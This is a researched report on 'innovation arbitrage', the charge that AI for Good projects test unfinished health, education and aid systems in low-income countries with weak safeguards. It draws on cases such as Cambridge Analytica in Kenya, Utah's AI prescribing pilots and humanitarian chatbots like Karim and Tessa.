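# Testing AI on the Global Majority: "innovation arbitrage" in AI for Good projects

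## The worry that poorer countries are used to test AI

Innovation arbitrage means choosing to deploy a new technology where rules, liability and scrutiny are weakest. In debates about artificial intelligence, the phrase now refers to the suspicion that developers test unfinished health, education and aid systems in low-income countries, under a charitable label, because mistakes there have few consequences for them. The label is usually "AI for Good", a loose name for AI projects that their backers present as serving social, humanitarian or development goals. Such projects include software that reads chest X-rays where there is no radiologist, tutoring programs for crowded schools, and systems that estimate which households are poor enough to receive cash. Some of these projects may do a great deal of good, and governments often invite them, but people disagree about who carries the risk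 while developers find out which ones work.

### Chowdhury's argument

The argument in its present form comes from Rumman Chowdhury, co-founder of Humane Intelligence, a nonprofit that tests AI systems, and the US State Department's first science envoy for AI. Her essay appeared in Compiler's *AI Action Summit Edition* (2025), a print issue that a nonprofit newsroom produced for the February 2025 summit in Paris. She begins by noting that company leaders, when asked how AI will improve humanity, say it will help hospitals and schools in poor regions. She grants that this is appealing, because few qualified people want to live in impoverished areas, local people who train as doctors or teachers often leave for better prospects, and those who stay are overworked. A teacher with fifty children may have no time for the one with a learning disability. Chowdhury expects that AI can fill some of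 these gaps.

If developers use these tools mostly in poorer places and apply them more cautiously in affluent ones, she argues, somebody should ask why. Richer economies may have stricter rules on labour, privacy and data, and a bad failure in a rural district of a poor country is unlikely to reach the major media, so a developer working there risks less liability and less embarrassment. She cites Uber as a precedent, accusing it of trying manipulative algorithms on drivers where worker protection was weakest. A company testing in poorer countries can gather data and improve its product at little cost to itself, then sell the better version in markets whose data protection and liability laws would have prevented testing on that scale.

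The rest of the essay is more original and mostly about money. Funders who want to build up AI in poorer countries pay for data, computing power and access to models, but rarely discuss tools for testing whether the resulting products are safe. AI for Good competitions offer large prizes to technical teams with roots in the community. Those teams often hire nobody to look for security, privacy or ethical flaws because they assume they can fix them after launch. Whether the flaws get fixed then depends on staff and budget, not on any duty to the user. Meanwhile, the companies that own the underlying models gain test data they would otherwise struggle to get. Chowdhury wants AI for Good money to also pay for safety, security and evaluation in the local context.

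This is a one-page opinion piece, and Chowdhury argues mostly from what could happen. She names no AI for Good project that followed the whole pattern. Apart from Uber, her main illustration is an imagined AI tutor in rural Malaysia that repeats prejudices about people from the country's east. She bases it on bias tests that her group, Humane Intelligence, ran with a Singapore government agency. The group also does the kind of testing she asks funders to pay for. None of this refutes her argument, but the evidence for it has to come from other sources.

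Other critics question whether AI for Good projects have been shown to do good. Lin, Kawakami and colleagues (2025) note that earlier research found limited evidence of tangible benefits for the communities the projects are meant to serve. Abeba Birhane, interviewed for the AI Now Institute's *AI for Good*, objects that many of the claims come from companies with an interest in the widest possible uptake, and that governments and investors are acting on promises. *The 'AI for Good' Agenda* (Hernández Jurado and Maitra, 2025) describes a habit of treating AI as a "magic bullet" for the United Nations' development goals. Limited evidence of benefit is not evidence of harm, and it is equally consistent with projects that work but that nobody has measured.

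Chowdhury's account implies a test for arbitrage, though she does not set it out formally. A project has the marks of arbitrage when the people it reaches have weaker safeguards than the developer's users at home, the lessons from the project go back to the developer, and local people bear the consequences of failures. The rest of this report assesses each project against these three conditions.

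All three conditions have to hold. "Weaker" means weaker than at home, so a Kenyan firm that tests a product on Kenyans under Kenyan law does not qualify, even if that law is weak. Arbitrage differs from neglect because the developer learns from the test. An aid agency that installs bad software and learns nothing from it has done harm, but no developer has used that harm to improve a product. A developer that compensates the people it injures, or pays a nurse to check each output before it reaches a patient, has taken on at least part of the cost of failure. These conditions are harder to apply when "the developer" is two parties. In the arrangement Chowdhury describes, a local team builds the product and a company elsewhere supplies the model. The company may be the one that learns, even if the team is sincere and well known in the community.

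### An older, approving use of the term

A decade before Chowdhury's essay, Adam Thierer of the Mercatus Center, a free-market research centre at George Mason University, used almost the same phrase with approval. In *Global Innovation Arbitrage* (2014), a post on the Technology Liberation Front, a blog hostile to technology regulation, he predicted that innovators would increasingly move to countries with friendlier laws, as capital already did. His main example was delivery drones. Amazon had begun testing them in Britain and had warned the US aviation regulator that it would move more of its research abroad unless it could soon fly them outdoors in the US. Thierer also quoted the investor Marc Andreessen, who had written that year of a "global arbitrage" around permissionless innovation, meaning the freedom to create new technologies without first asking the authorities.

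Two years later, the Technology Liberation Front's *Global Innovation Arbitrage* (2016) offered a better example, reporting that Domino's and Flirtey, an American drone company, had permission to test pizza delivery by drone in New Zealand. If the test succeeded, Domino's planned to extend the service to six more countries, not including the United States. For readers who thought pizza delivery trivial, Thierer added that medicines might come next. By 2018, when the Technology Liberation Front published *The Economist on Innovation Arbitrage*, he had settled on a definition of the term: the movement of "ideas, innovations, or operations" to jurisdictions more hospitable to entrepreneurs.

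The reasoning behind the approval is clearest in Thierer's 2020 essay *Voice, Exit, and Innovation*. He borrows from the economist Albert Hirschman, who held that people in a failing organisation can complain ("voice") or leave ("exit"), and that complaints carry more weight when leaving is a real possibility. On this view, a company that can take its work elsewhere gives its government a reason to ask whether an old rule still serves any purpose. Thierer concedes that some technologies will have troubling uses and may need new policies, but he would restrict them in advance only as a last resort. He also credits Uber with opening up taxi markets after decades of failed reform.

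Both uses describe the same kind of act, which falls under what legal scholars call regulatory arbitrage. Pollman (2019), in *Tech, Regulatory Arbitrage, and Limits*, defines this as structuring an activity to take advantage of gaps or differences in the law. The United Nations University's *The AI Governance Arbitrage* compares it to merchants docking a few miles along the coast to avoid a king's tax.

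Thierer and Chowdhury differ over who loses from innovation arbitrage. Thierer addressed his warning on the Technology Liberation Front to American policymakers because he thinks the loser is the country that innovators leave. Chowdhury is concerned about the people who live where the innovators arrive. They also have different rules in mind, as Thierer was thinking of a slow aviation regulator and Chowdhury of data protection and liability laws. It is possible that the regulator was an obstacle and that the laws protect people.

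The New Zealand drone deliveries are a useful test of the three conditions. Two are fairly clearly met, since American rules were stricter and Domino's meant to apply the lessons in other markets. But a New Zealander hit by a falling drone could have gone to the courts, the newspapers or an aviation authority, and anyone who disliked the experiment could have had their pizza delivered by car. A patient at the only clinic in a district may have no such remedies and nowhere else to go. In Hirschman's terms, that patient lacks both voice and exit, while the company can still leave.

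The approving use also extends to poorer countries. Project DISCO's *Have Drone Will Travel*, a post on a technology-industry policy site, describes Google moving its drone tests to Australia and Amazon moving its tests to India. The Humanitarian Leadership Academy's *Humanitarian AI podcast series* includes a practitioner's account of Rwanda's "experimentation culture", in which public policy encourages testing and tolerates failure. A government may keep its rules light on purpose, in exchange for skills, investment or services that it could not otherwise get. It may also have light rules because it lacks the resources to write or enforce heavier ones, in which case the openness is hardly a choice. *AI regulation*, an article on how states and technology platforms respond to each other, describes a repeated cycle in which governments impose a narrow rule, platforms comply with it or evade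 it, and governments close the loophole. Closing loopholes takes lawyers, inspectors and bargaining power, so a state that is short of these may leave them open.

### Ethics dumping, beta-testing and humanitarian experimentation

Research ethicists developed a similar worry from drug trials. They use the term *ethics dumping* for moving research or practices that people at home would refuse to places with weaker protection. *Ethics dumping in artificial intelligence*, by Bélisle-Pipon and Victor, traces the name to trade, where a large firm "dumps" cheap goods on a market until its local competitors fail. The classic cases are trials in poorly supervised settings, where the local population takes the risk and may never share in the benefits. Bélisle-Pipon and Victor extend the term to any developer or regulator that leaves ethical decisions to users who lack the means to make them. This broader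 sense does not depend on location and includes even OpenAI's reluctance, as of 2024, to watermark ChatGPT's text. The narrower sense is more useful here. It differs from arbitrage because the wrong lies in the practice itself, whether or not a developer learns anything from it.

Beta-testing means giving an early version of software to real users, who find faults that its engineers missed. Mohamed, Png and Isaac (2020), two of them researchers at DeepMind, argue in *Decolonial AI* that testing predictive systems has in several cases continued a colonial pattern. They note that Britain used its colonies as a laboratory for new medical and scientific practices, and that early gynaecology relied on experiments on enslaved Black women. One of their modern cases is Cambridge Analytica, which tested its election tools in Nigeria and Kenya, intending to use them in Britain and the United States.

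Two of their other cases, however, happened inside rich countries. One is a New Zealand government algorithm for child welfare that initially targeted Māori, and the other is the data company Palantir's experimental policing software in New Orleans, which went ahead without public approval. The pattern they describe therefore follows long-standing inequalities of power, which can exist within a single country, whereas arbitrage depends on a difference between the rules in two places. New Zealand appears in both literatures, as a haven for drones and as a state that tested on an indigenous minority, which is a reason not to classify whole countries as either testers or tested.

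*Humanitarian experimentation* means trying unproven technology on people who depend on aid, such as refugees who must have their irises scanned to receive food rations. It is defined by this dependence rather than by the choice of a country with lax laws. People who need the rations cannot freely refuse the scan, even in a country with strict laws.

### What "Global Majority" covers

Chowdhury describes the Global Majority as the potential testing ground. Jonathan Julion, an AI ethicist writing in the same issue of Compiler, uses the term for the countries of Africa, Asia, Latin America and the Caribbean. They are called the majority because most of the world's people live there, though many authors say "Global South" instead. This definition includes Japan and Singapore if it is read as purely geographic. *The Global Majority in International AI Governance* (Okolo and Raji, 2026) adds Oceania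 but restricts the term to countries with a history of social and economic marginalisation, where outsiders have cast communities as ethnic minorities. It still has to treat China as an exception, because China has the computing power, data and expertise that most of the others lack.

Several scholars object to such umbrella terms. Png (2022), in *At the Tensions of South and North*, finds "Global South" useful for building solidarity but warns that it hides real disagreements between the governments it groups together. For *Same Stereotypes, Different Term*, Radiya-Dixit and Christin (2025) interviewed 20 AI ethics scholars and practitioners about the phrase. They conclude that it lumps together countries with very different political power and technology, serves as a polite word for "underdeveloped", and implies that people in these countries do not understand technology and only receive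 it from abroad. Many interviewees felt pressure to use it anyway because of how funding and research work. Radiya-Dixit and Christin acknowledge that their sample was small, English-speaking and highly educated, but their main warning, that a replacement term may inherit the old stereotypes, does not depend on the sample's size. They recommend naming particular regions and communities.

In the argument about arbitrage, "weaker safeguards" is a claim about a particular law in a particular year, so anyone who alleges that a developer went to Africa for its lax rules should be able to name the country and the rule. By July 2025, on Okolo and Raji's count, 13 African countries had AI strategies or draft policies, and Nigeria and Kenya had AI bills before their legislatures. The African Union also had a continental strategy, though it is not binding.

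### Pilots, predictors and language models

Many of the disputed projects begin as pilots, which are limited deployments meant to show whether a system works before wider use. A few clinics might use the system for some months while someone compares their results with earlier ones, or with those of clinics that don't use it. The ministry or funder then expands the project, changes it or drops it. In *On the frontier of AI*, Frontier Tech Hub staff who have tested AI in low-resource settings since 2017, with partners in 24 countries, report that some ideas worked and others did not, which is roughly what honest piloting should produce. Pilots are looser than regulatory sandboxes because people can call a project a pilot without involving a regulator. The legal researcher Thiago Moraes, also in Compiler, describes sandboxes as controlled, time-limited tests in which regulators and innovators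 assess a technology together against existing law.

Most of the systems in these pilots are one of two kinds. One kind, a predictor, uses data about a case to produce a score. For example, it might give a chest X-ray a score of 0.8, and a clinic with a cut-off of 0.6 would then send the patient for a tuberculosis test. Because the score is about a fact that someone can later check, evaluators can count the sick patients the system missed and the healthy ones it flagged.

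A large language model (LLM) is an AI system trained on text that answers questions and writes in ordinary language. Its output is harder to grade than that of a narrower system. Two good replies to a mother asking about a feverish infant may share hardly a sentence, and a dangerous reply may have a single wrong clause that reads as smoothly as the rest. Chowdhury argues that generative systems can fail in many more ways than the algorithms of Uber's early years, because they can confidently repeat biases or invent answers, and that in early 2025 testers had no clear standard for how much harm was too much.

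### Arbitrage that nobody planned

Anyone who says an organisation "chose" a place for its weak rules is alleging a motive. Chowdhury does this when she defines innovation arbitrage as the "careful exploitation" of regulatory gaps, as do Mohamed and colleagues when they write of organisations that use other countries specifically because safeguards are missing there. Such a motive is difficult to prove without an internal document or an executive's admission, and it may not exist. Drawing on a study of biomedical research in China, Bélisle-Pipon and Victor accept that ethics dumping, though often deliberate, sometimes comes from researchers who do not know what counts as improper in an unfamiliar place.

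The three conditions can hold without any such motive. Suppose a foundation gives a prize to a local start-up that builds a mathematics tutor on a foreign company's LLM. The prize covers data and computing. The founders know the schools and mean well, but they hire nobody to test the tutor in the language that half the pupils speak at home. The country has a privacy law but hardly any inspectors. The foreign company uses the pupils' questions to improve its model, and when the tutor explains fractions wrongly, the pupils repeat the mistake in their exams. All three conditions are met, though nobody chose the country for its weak rules. A company could also go abroad because the rules are light, but test carefully and compensate people for any harm it causes.

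An accusation of deliberate arbitrage needs evidence of why a developer chose a particular country. To check the conditions it worked under, an investigator needs the law in both countries, the contract terms on data, and some record of who bore the losses when the system failed. Courts and regulators are the natural remedy when a developer seeks out weak rules on purpose, while funders can fix much of the unplanned arbitrage by changing what their grants pay for. Chowdhury's proposal that AI for Good money should also fund testing fits unplanned arbitrage better than her definition does.

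## What a developer gains by testing where rules are weak

Weak rules attract a developer only if they change what a test costs or what it yields. Chowdhury's essay in Compiler names the ingredients: regulation, liability, press attention and data that are hard to get. They fit into a single sum:

**Net gain = value of what is learned − cost of compliance − (chance of a serious failure × chance of being held liable × damages)**

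The part in brackets is an expected cost, the average over many similar projects, so a one-in-ten chance of paying $10 million counts as $1 million. A company can make the same choices without calculating this sum if it drops the tests it finds too slow or risky at home and continues those that go smoothly abroad.

### Why the terms differ between countries

The value of what a developer learns depends mostly on how rare the data are. A firm that sells X-ray software can buy images of healthy lungs anywhere, but it may struggle to find many images of advanced tuberculosis in a rich country. Sometimes the purpose is to collect the data itself, as with the iris scans that the cryptocurrency project Worldcoin collected. *Technology and Innovation Report 2025*, from the UN's trade and development body, UNCTAD, describes a cycle in which data create value, which pays for collecting more data.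 The developer gains less if lessons from one country don't apply in the market where it hopes to sell, or if a privacy law limits what data it may keep and reuse.

Compliance means paying for licences, lawyers, privacy paperwork and staff to check a system's output. The US state of Utah, for example, lets companies test AI under temporary exemptions from state rules. According to the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Regulatory Relief Process*, an applicant must give officials a working demonstration to attack, along with its privacy policy, customer agreement and insurance policy. If the product includes generative AI, the applicant must also list the attacks it has already tried. A developer testing in a country with no such office spends nothing on this process.

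UNCTAD observes that large countries can try to regulate multinational AI companies, while smaller ones may lack the institutions and economic weight to do so. It also reports that 118 countries, mostly in the Global South, belong to none of seven major international initiatives on governing AI. This matters less than it might seem, since only one of the seven is a binding treaty, and bargaining power probably matters more. Compiler reports that Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, threatened to leave the European Union if its AI Act became too cumbersome to comply with. He was talking about where to sell, not where to test, but the threat shows that companies consider the burden of regulation when choosing where to operate. A small country has less to offer a company that makes such a threat.

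The chance of a serious failure is usually higher abroad, because the developer built the product on data from other populations and fewer specialists are there to catch its mistakes. By itself, this higher chance should make a developer more careful, but its effect depends on the two numbers it is multiplied by.

A developer can be held liable for a failure only if somebody notices the harm, connects it to the product and finds a court that will hear the case. Compiler reports that when a Kenyan court tried to hold Meta to account over its platforms, the company argued that the court had no jurisdiction over an American firm. Even if such an argument fails, the other side has to spend time and money answering it.

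Damages include fines, compensation and sales lost to bad publicity. News coverage affects both this term and the previous one, since a failure that nobody reports rarely leads to a lawsuit. Ekdale and Tully's *African Elections as a Testing Ground* examines how four Nigerian and Kenyan newspapers covered a scandal over foreign election consultants, and finds that they relied heavily on international reporting. If that holds more widely, a failure that foreign outlets ignore may get little coverage even in the country where it happened.

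### An invented example

Suppose a company can test a diagnostic app at home or in a poorer country. The figures here are invented and in millions of dollars.

Home: 5 − 3 − (0.2 × 0.5 × 10) = 1

Abroad: 4 − 0.5 − (0.3 × 0.02 × 1) ≈ 3.5

A test abroad is worth three and a half times as much to the company as one at home, even though the company learns less from it and the product is more likely to fail. Cheaper compliance adds 2.5 to the test's value and lower expected liability adds about 1, while learning less subtracts 1.

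Weak liability also affects how carefully the company works abroad. For example, a repair might cost $100,000 and cut the chance of a serious failure by ten percentage points. At home, the repair saves the company 0.1 × 0.5 × $10 million, or $500,000, in expected damages, so the company makes it. Abroad, it saves 0.1 × 0.02 × $1 million, or $2,000, so a company that considers only its own finances does not make it. If a serious failure abroad does $5 million of harm, the expected harm is $1.5 million, of which the company expects to pay $6,000. Local people bear the rest, which is the third condition of arbitrage.

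Now add two safeguards. The company pays 0.5 for a local evaluation, which means testing the app with the people, languages and equipment of the place where it will be used. The country also makes liability real, with a 30% chance that the company must pay $5 million after a failure:

Abroad with safeguards: 4 − 0.5 − 0.5 − (0.3 × 0.3 × 5) = 2.55

The project abroad is still worth more than the one at home. The $100,000 repair now saves $150,000. This calculation understates the benefit, because a decent evaluation should also lower the chance of failure, which the example keeps at 0.3.

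The result depends on what safeguards cost. If the evaluation cost 2.5 instead of 0.5, the project abroad would net 0.55 and the company would stay at home. If the poorer country copied the home country's compliance costs and liability in full, the sum would be 4 − 3 − (0.3 × 0.5 × 10) = −0.5, and nobody would run the test there. Whether that would be a loss depends on how much the app helps patients, which the sum leaves out because it covers only the developer's costs and benefits.

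Different safeguards act on different terms:

| Safeguard | What it changes |
|---|---|
| Approval before launch | Raises the cost of compliance; lowers the chance of failure if the reviewers are competent |
| Local evaluation | Raises the cost of compliance; lowers the chance of failure if the developer acts on the results |
| Limits on keeping, reusing or selling data | Lower the value of what is learned; add some compliance cost |
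| A duty to report incidents | Raises the chance of being held liable |
| A ban on contract terms that disclaim liability | Raises the chance of being held liable |
| Fines and awards in proportion to the harm | Raise damages |
| Compulsory insurance | Adds a premium to compliance; ensures that there is money to pay damages |

UNCTAD expects little from companies' voluntary safeguards. It argues that without outside oversight, businesses are unlikely to put ethics first because doing so might make them less competitive and reduce returns to investors. The invented company that skips its repair is in that position.

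### Cambridge Analytica in Kenya and Nigeria

Mohamed and colleagues describe one of the few real cases in which someone explicitly alleges this motive. They write that Cambridge Analytica, the British voter-profiling consultancy that became notorious in 2018 for its use of Facebook data, chose Kenya and Nigeria partly because their data protection laws were weaker than Britain's. They cite no source for that motive.

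There was a gap in data protection law at the time of the campaigns. *How the Nigerian and Kenyan media handled Cambridge Analytica* (Ekdale, 2020) reports that Kenya's president had only recently signed a data protection act, more than two years after the last campaign. Nigeria's comparable regulation was also new.

The firm's work in Kenya began with the 2013 election, when it carried out 47,000 face-to-face surveys for Uhuru Kenyatta's party, according to Global Voices' *Data and Democracy* (2017). Daily Nation's *How Jubilee reaped poll wins from ties with Cambridge Analytica* quotes a 2015 document in which the firm proposed a national survey and an audit of the party's organisation. For the 2017 election, the BBC relayed Kenyan press reports that the firm was working from the seventh floor of the party's headquarters. The firm refused to comment on those reports. The BBC also cited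 an estimate by the charity Privacy International that the contract was worth $6 million.

In 2018 Britain's Channel 4 secretly filmed Mark Turnbull, one of the firm's managing directors, saying that the firm had rebranded Kenyatta's party twice, written its manifesto and "staged the whole thing". The party admitted to less, according to the headline of Africanews' *Kenya's ruling party says it hired Cambridge Analytica affiliate for branding* (2018). Videos smearing Kenyatta's opponent also circulated in 2017. Plaut, of the Institute of Commonwealth Studies, writes that nobody knows who made them and that the firm denied involvement, though he finds the denial hard to reconcile with Turnbull's boast.

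The best-known account of Cambridge Analytica's work on Nigeria's 2015 election is a Guardian investigation, which Quartz's *Cambridge Analytica tried to sway Nigeria's last elections with Buhari's hacked emails* summarises. An unnamed Nigerian billionaire reportedly paid the firm about £2 million to help President Goodluck Jonathan by attacking his rival, Muhammadu Buhari. Israeli hackers reportedly supplied Buhari's private emails, but Jonathan lost the election.

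Sceptics cite that defeat as part of their case. *Claims about Cambridge Analytica's role in Africa should be taken with a pinch of salt*, written by three British academics for The Conversation, argues that various people had an interest in exaggerating the firm's influence. Laterza, in *Cambridge Analytica African elections Western double standards*, replies that the academics dismiss worrying evidence as business as usual. Their dispute about the votes hardly matters for the question of arbitrage, because a developer can learn as much from a campaign that fails as from one that succeeds.

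It matters more whether the firm took lessons home. Ekdale and Tully, summarising their study for The Conversation, say it used African elections to try out tactics that it later exported to more lucrative markets. The dates are only partly consistent with this, because the British referendum and the American presidential election of 2016 both came before Kenya's 2017 vote. Only the firm's work in 2013 and 2015 could have been a rehearsal for them. Using surveys, branding and stolen emails is also not much like testing an algorithm. According to The News International's *Data leaks*, leaked company files show large payments for "pretty basic social science research".

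The fees suggest a simpler motive. African Arguments' *Corporate weaponization of social media platforms threatens democracy* (2020) calls Kenya a lucrative market for consultants, because elections there are winner-take-all and candidates spend accordingly. It also attributes the country's appeal as a testing ground to its good internet and phone networks. A $6 million contract would have been reason enough to take the work even if the firm had learned nothing. The record supports one of the three conditions, weaker safeguards. It is plausible that Kenyans and Nigerians bore the harm, but there is little evidence that the firm brought lessons back. This was also not an AI for Good project, since the clients were politicians and their backers, who were paying for help to win.

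### The claim about Uber

Chowdhury's own precedent is Uber, which she says tried manipulative algorithms on drivers where labour law was weakest. She calls this an "explicit strategy" but names no country, algorithm or document, so the claim rests on her word alone and is less well supported than the Cambridge Analytica story.

Showing that Uber chose where to test features because labour rules were weak would take specific evidence. A company that operates in dozens of countries has to launch each new feature somewhere first, and a launch in a country with weak labour law proves little if the company also launches features in strict ones. An internal plan that ranked markets by their labour rules would be strong evidence. So would a record of the riskiest features repeatedly appearing first where drivers had the least protection. Without either, Uber's case illustrates how the incentive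 could work but is poor evidence that it did.

### Utah's AI prescriptions

Rich jurisdictions also loosen rules to attract tests. In October 2026 Utah let Nolla Health, an American start-up, use AI to issue first prescriptions for acne without a visit to a doctor. The state had temporarily relaxed its professional rules to allow this. The service starts at $4.99 a month (Bruce, 2026, *Utah approves 1st AI pilot to issue initial prescriptions*, Becker's Hospital Review). Utah is a destination for innovation arbitrage in Thierer's sense.

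ASCO AI in Oncology's *Utah Pilot Tests AI-Issued Initial Prescriptions* (2026) describes how the pilot loosens supervision in stages. For the first 100 patients, a physician approves every prescription before it goes out. For the next 500, the system prescribes by itself and a physician reviews its decisions daily. After that, physicians check a weekly sample. The system can prescribe only approved topical treatments, and it turns away severe cases.

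The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Frequently Asked Questions* gives longer intervals for the later reviews (weekly, then monthly) but stricter conditions for reaching them. Two physicians must approve each early prescription. The company can apply to move on only after the AI and the physicians have agreed in at least 95% of hundreds of cases and the AI has never missed a warning sign that should have stopped it. The company must report a severe injury or data breach to the regulator within 24 hours, and every prescription then returns to physician review. This return to review works as a stopping rule, a result fixed in advance at which a deployment must pause or end.

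Other terms deal with who pays for harm. The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy* (2026), its signed contract with Nolla, bars the company from disclaiming liability for physical, medical or legal harm in its terms of service and from selling users' data. According to the state's published answers, patients keep their right to sue for malpractice, and the company must carry insurance or set aside its own money. Utah cut one part of the compliance cost but left the chance of liability and the damages largely intact. It also made a serious failure less likely by limiting the AI to acne creams.

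Utah's first prescribing pilot, in which a company called Doctronic used AI to renew existing prescriptions, was already live when the state's medical board heard of it. In April 2026 the Utah Medical Licensing Board (2026) protested in writing and urged the state to suspend the pilot immediately. The board has since set up a working group that sees new proposals before approval. The state has also removed two drugs from Doctronic's list, and physicians must now check refills in advance until 250 prescriptions have been filled in each group of medicines, instead of 250 in total. Public Citizen (2026), a consumer group, warned in May that staged designs of this kind turn continuous human review into occasional review. Sara Gerke, a law professor, pointed out in an interview with ASCO AI in Oncology that a state can waive only its own rules, and asked whether Nolla's system needs approval as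 a medical device under federal law.

These disputes are possible because the state publishes the agreements, and a licensing board, a consumer group and a law professor had the standing and the time to read them. The published safeguards help readers judge whether a test was arbitrage, because they specify who checks the output, what stops the project, who owns the data and who pays for an injury. The test's location alone, whether Utah or Kenya, is not enough to tell. A health ministry in a poorer country could copy most of Utah's contract at little expense.

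Enforcement still depends on where the trial is run. A right to sue helps patients only as far as local courts can enforce it, and a 24-hour reporting duty requires an official to receive the report. Where courts are slow, insurance bought before the first patient enrols may protect people better than a right to sue afterwards. Acne is also a relatively low-risk condition to start with, since a patient who distrusts the app can usually see a doctor or wait.

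### Other reasons to work abroad

Many developers would go to poorer countries even if the rules there were as strict as at home. One reason is that the need is greater. Chakravorti (2025), in *How to Make AI More Useful*, argues that the 6.7 billion people of the developing world have plenty of uses for modest, targeted AI in farming, health and schooling, and that they trust AI more than people elsewhere do. Nolla's chief executive, quoted in ASCO AI in Oncology, makes a similar case for Utah, saying that AI will matter most where it brings people care they would otherwise go without. Governments may also welcome a project because they want the service. The director of Utah's AI office, for example, called Nolla's pilot a significant step towards better access to health care. Staff, offices and fieldwork may also be cheaper. Paying lower wages to nurses who check an AI's output saves the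 developer money without reducing patients' protection.

A rough way to separate these motives from arbitrage is to redo the sum for the foreign project under the home country's rules and see whether the project is still worthwhile. In the invented example the result fell to −0.5, so the project was worthwhile only because the rules were light. If greater need raised the value of the test abroad from 4 to 6, the result under home rules would be 6 − 3 − 1.5 = 1.5, which is still better than staying at home. A developer in that position has a good reason to go abroad that is unrelated to weak law, but it may still take advantage of the weak law once there and leave the $100,000 repair undone.

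## How aid funding and the word "pilot" lower the checks

The invented company in the last section paid for its own test, learned from it and could be sued over it. Aid projects divide these roles. A foundation pays, a technology company supplies the model, a charity runs the service and a ministry gives official backing, so each has some reason to assume that another has checked the product. A patient's protection also depends partly on whether the organisers call their work research.

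### From grant call to first user

Proposals in this field are often vague about where the system will run, and a funder cannot judge whether a project meets a local need without knowing where it is. *Whose Good, Whose Place?* (Nemkova, Indukuri and Charles, 2026) reviewed 112 papers on "agentic" AI for social good, meaning systems that plan, coordinate or act towards a goal. Of these, 82 named no place and only 28 reported any real-world use or test. Papers on health or the environment named a place 37–40% of the time, compared with 13% for papers on institutions and social policy, although systems of that kind depend heavily on local law. The review coded only titles and abstracts, so some papers may name a place in the full text.

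*Designing Culturally Aligned AI Systems For Social Good in Non-Western Contexts* (Dennison, Jain and colleagues, 2026) describes what happens after the proposal. It covers eight projects in seven countries, including a text-message service for mothers, a chatbot for cataract patients and a reading test for children. All were operated by nonprofits and free to users. In six, a non-governmental organisation (NGO) ran the project and a technology company did the technical work. The other two, the maternal health service PROMPTS and the farming adviser FarmerChat, belonged to organisations large enough to build their own AI. The study is based on interviews with 17 developers and subject experts, not with patients or farmers, and two of its four authors had helped to build three of the tools.

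This division of work makes checking harder. The company's engineers see little of the clinic, and the NGO, which knows the users, may have nobody who can examine a model. One African developer told the researchers that many NGOs in poorer settings cannot match technology companies' salaries.

Safety depended mostly on people reading what the AI wrote. Doctors reviewed every message from CataractBot before a patient received it. PROMPTS used a small screening program to sort questions. The AI answered about 80% of them, and helpdesk staff took the urgent and medical ones. ASHABot, which serves community health workers in India, forwarded the questions it could not answer to local experts. Human review protects patients only if someone pays for the reviewers' time, and these experts had other jobs and often replied too late, so some health workers left the patient without guidance.

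Formal approval can come from an organisation that did little of this checking. PROMPTS started in a county only after the county government signed an agreement, and the service carried the county's name so that mothers would trust it. This usefully gives mothers a public body to complain to, but it also means they trust the service because of the county's reputation, whether or not anyone at the county has tested it.

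The budget has to cover much more than the launch, because model fees rise with the number of users, reference material goes out of date, and reviewers need wages. For Shiksha Copilot, which drafts lesson plans for Indian teachers, teachers had to review roughly 800 plans for each of six grades in every state, or nearly 5,000 per state, and must repeat the work whenever the curriculum changes. A staff member said this threatened the project's long-term survival. Across the eight projects, teams checked for accuracy and obviously dangerous output, but did not check for subtler harms such as caste bias because they lacked the time and money. This is the best evidence so far for Chowdhury's complaint that AI for Good funding leaves too little for safety testing, although Dennison and colleagues did not examine the grants themselves.

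There is also a good case for small pilots. FarmerChat's early, limited release showed that its speech recognition confused similar-sounding words and so gave farmers wrong advice. The developers could detect this fault only with real accents and vocabulary, and a pilot with 500 users exposes far fewer people to it than a release to 500,000. Delay can also do harm. A PROMPTS developer said the team trained its own model for poorly supported African languages because waiting a year for commercial models to improve might have left hundreds of thousands of mothers without answers.

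### How AI gets into aid agencies

Those eight projects at least began with a decision to use AI. In humanitarian agencies, AI often arrives without one. For the digital rights group Access Now, Coppi (2026), in *Reinventing Humanitarian Aid Procurement for the Age of AI*, interviewed 70 people in and around the aid sector and concluded that algorithmic systems enter it "mostly by the backdoor". Normal purchasing procedures cover only some of the routes:

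| How the system arrives | Example | Usual check |
|---|---|---|
| The agency buys or licenses it | A paid subscription | Purchasing procedure |
| The agency builds it, alone or with a partner | A custom chatbot | A mix of project management and purchasing |
| Staff start using it themselves | A chatbot on a personal phone | None, or limits on what staff can install |
| A supplier adds it to existing software | An update with new AI features | A notice of changed terms |

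The third route is probably the most common. Coppi cites a survey of 2,500 aid workers in which 93% had tried AI tools, but only 8% of organisations had integrated them. Many workers use free accounts, which have weaker privacy and security than paid ones.

None of the organisations Coppi consulted had an official procedure for buying algorithmic systems. Staff improvise by searching product descriptions for keywords, or by examining requests from teams that work on protecting people more closely than requests from administrative offices. Several experts described due diligence as a box-ticking exercise in which each side trusts the other to assess the risks, and nobody is responsible for confirming that an assessment exists. Many interviewees opposed adding a compulsory AI procedure because their procurement teams already struggle with paperwork and the sector is short of money. The closure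 of USAID, the American aid agency, in 2025 has left aid agencies more dependent on the companies they are supposed to check.

An American case shows how the fourth route can go wrong. The National Eating Disorders Association used a chatbot called Tessa, which gave only answers that researchers had written in advance. Its supplier, Cass, then added generative AI as part of an upgrade, and Tessa began giving potentially harmful answers. Cass says its contract allowed the change, while the association says it never knew about the change and would not have approved it. A test before launch would have missed the problem because the generative AI was added later.

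Tessa's link to aid work is through Cass, which developed Karim, a psychotherapy chatbot for Syrian refugees, when it was called X2AI. Karim is a central case in Mirca Madianou's 2021 study of humanitarian chatbots, which Paudel (2022) summarises in *Nonhuman humanitarianism*. Madianou interviewed donors, developers, aid workers and others, observed hackathons and industry events, and tried the chatbots herself. She found that the chatbots could handle set phrases but not long or complicated questions, and that many did little more than a page of frequently asked questions would. Aid agencies often released them through apps such as WhatsApp without a formal data-protection agreement with the app's owner. She suspected that agencies also wanted to cut costs, though they did not say so.

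Madianou's main charge, which is close to Chowdhury's, is that companies use humanitarian chatbots to test products they later sell in rich countries. X2AI offered Karim to refugees in place of a therapist, but marketed Tess, a similar American product, as a supplement to therapists, with licensed therapists available. If this account is right, the first of the three conditions is clearly met, because the refugees had weaker safeguards than the Americans.

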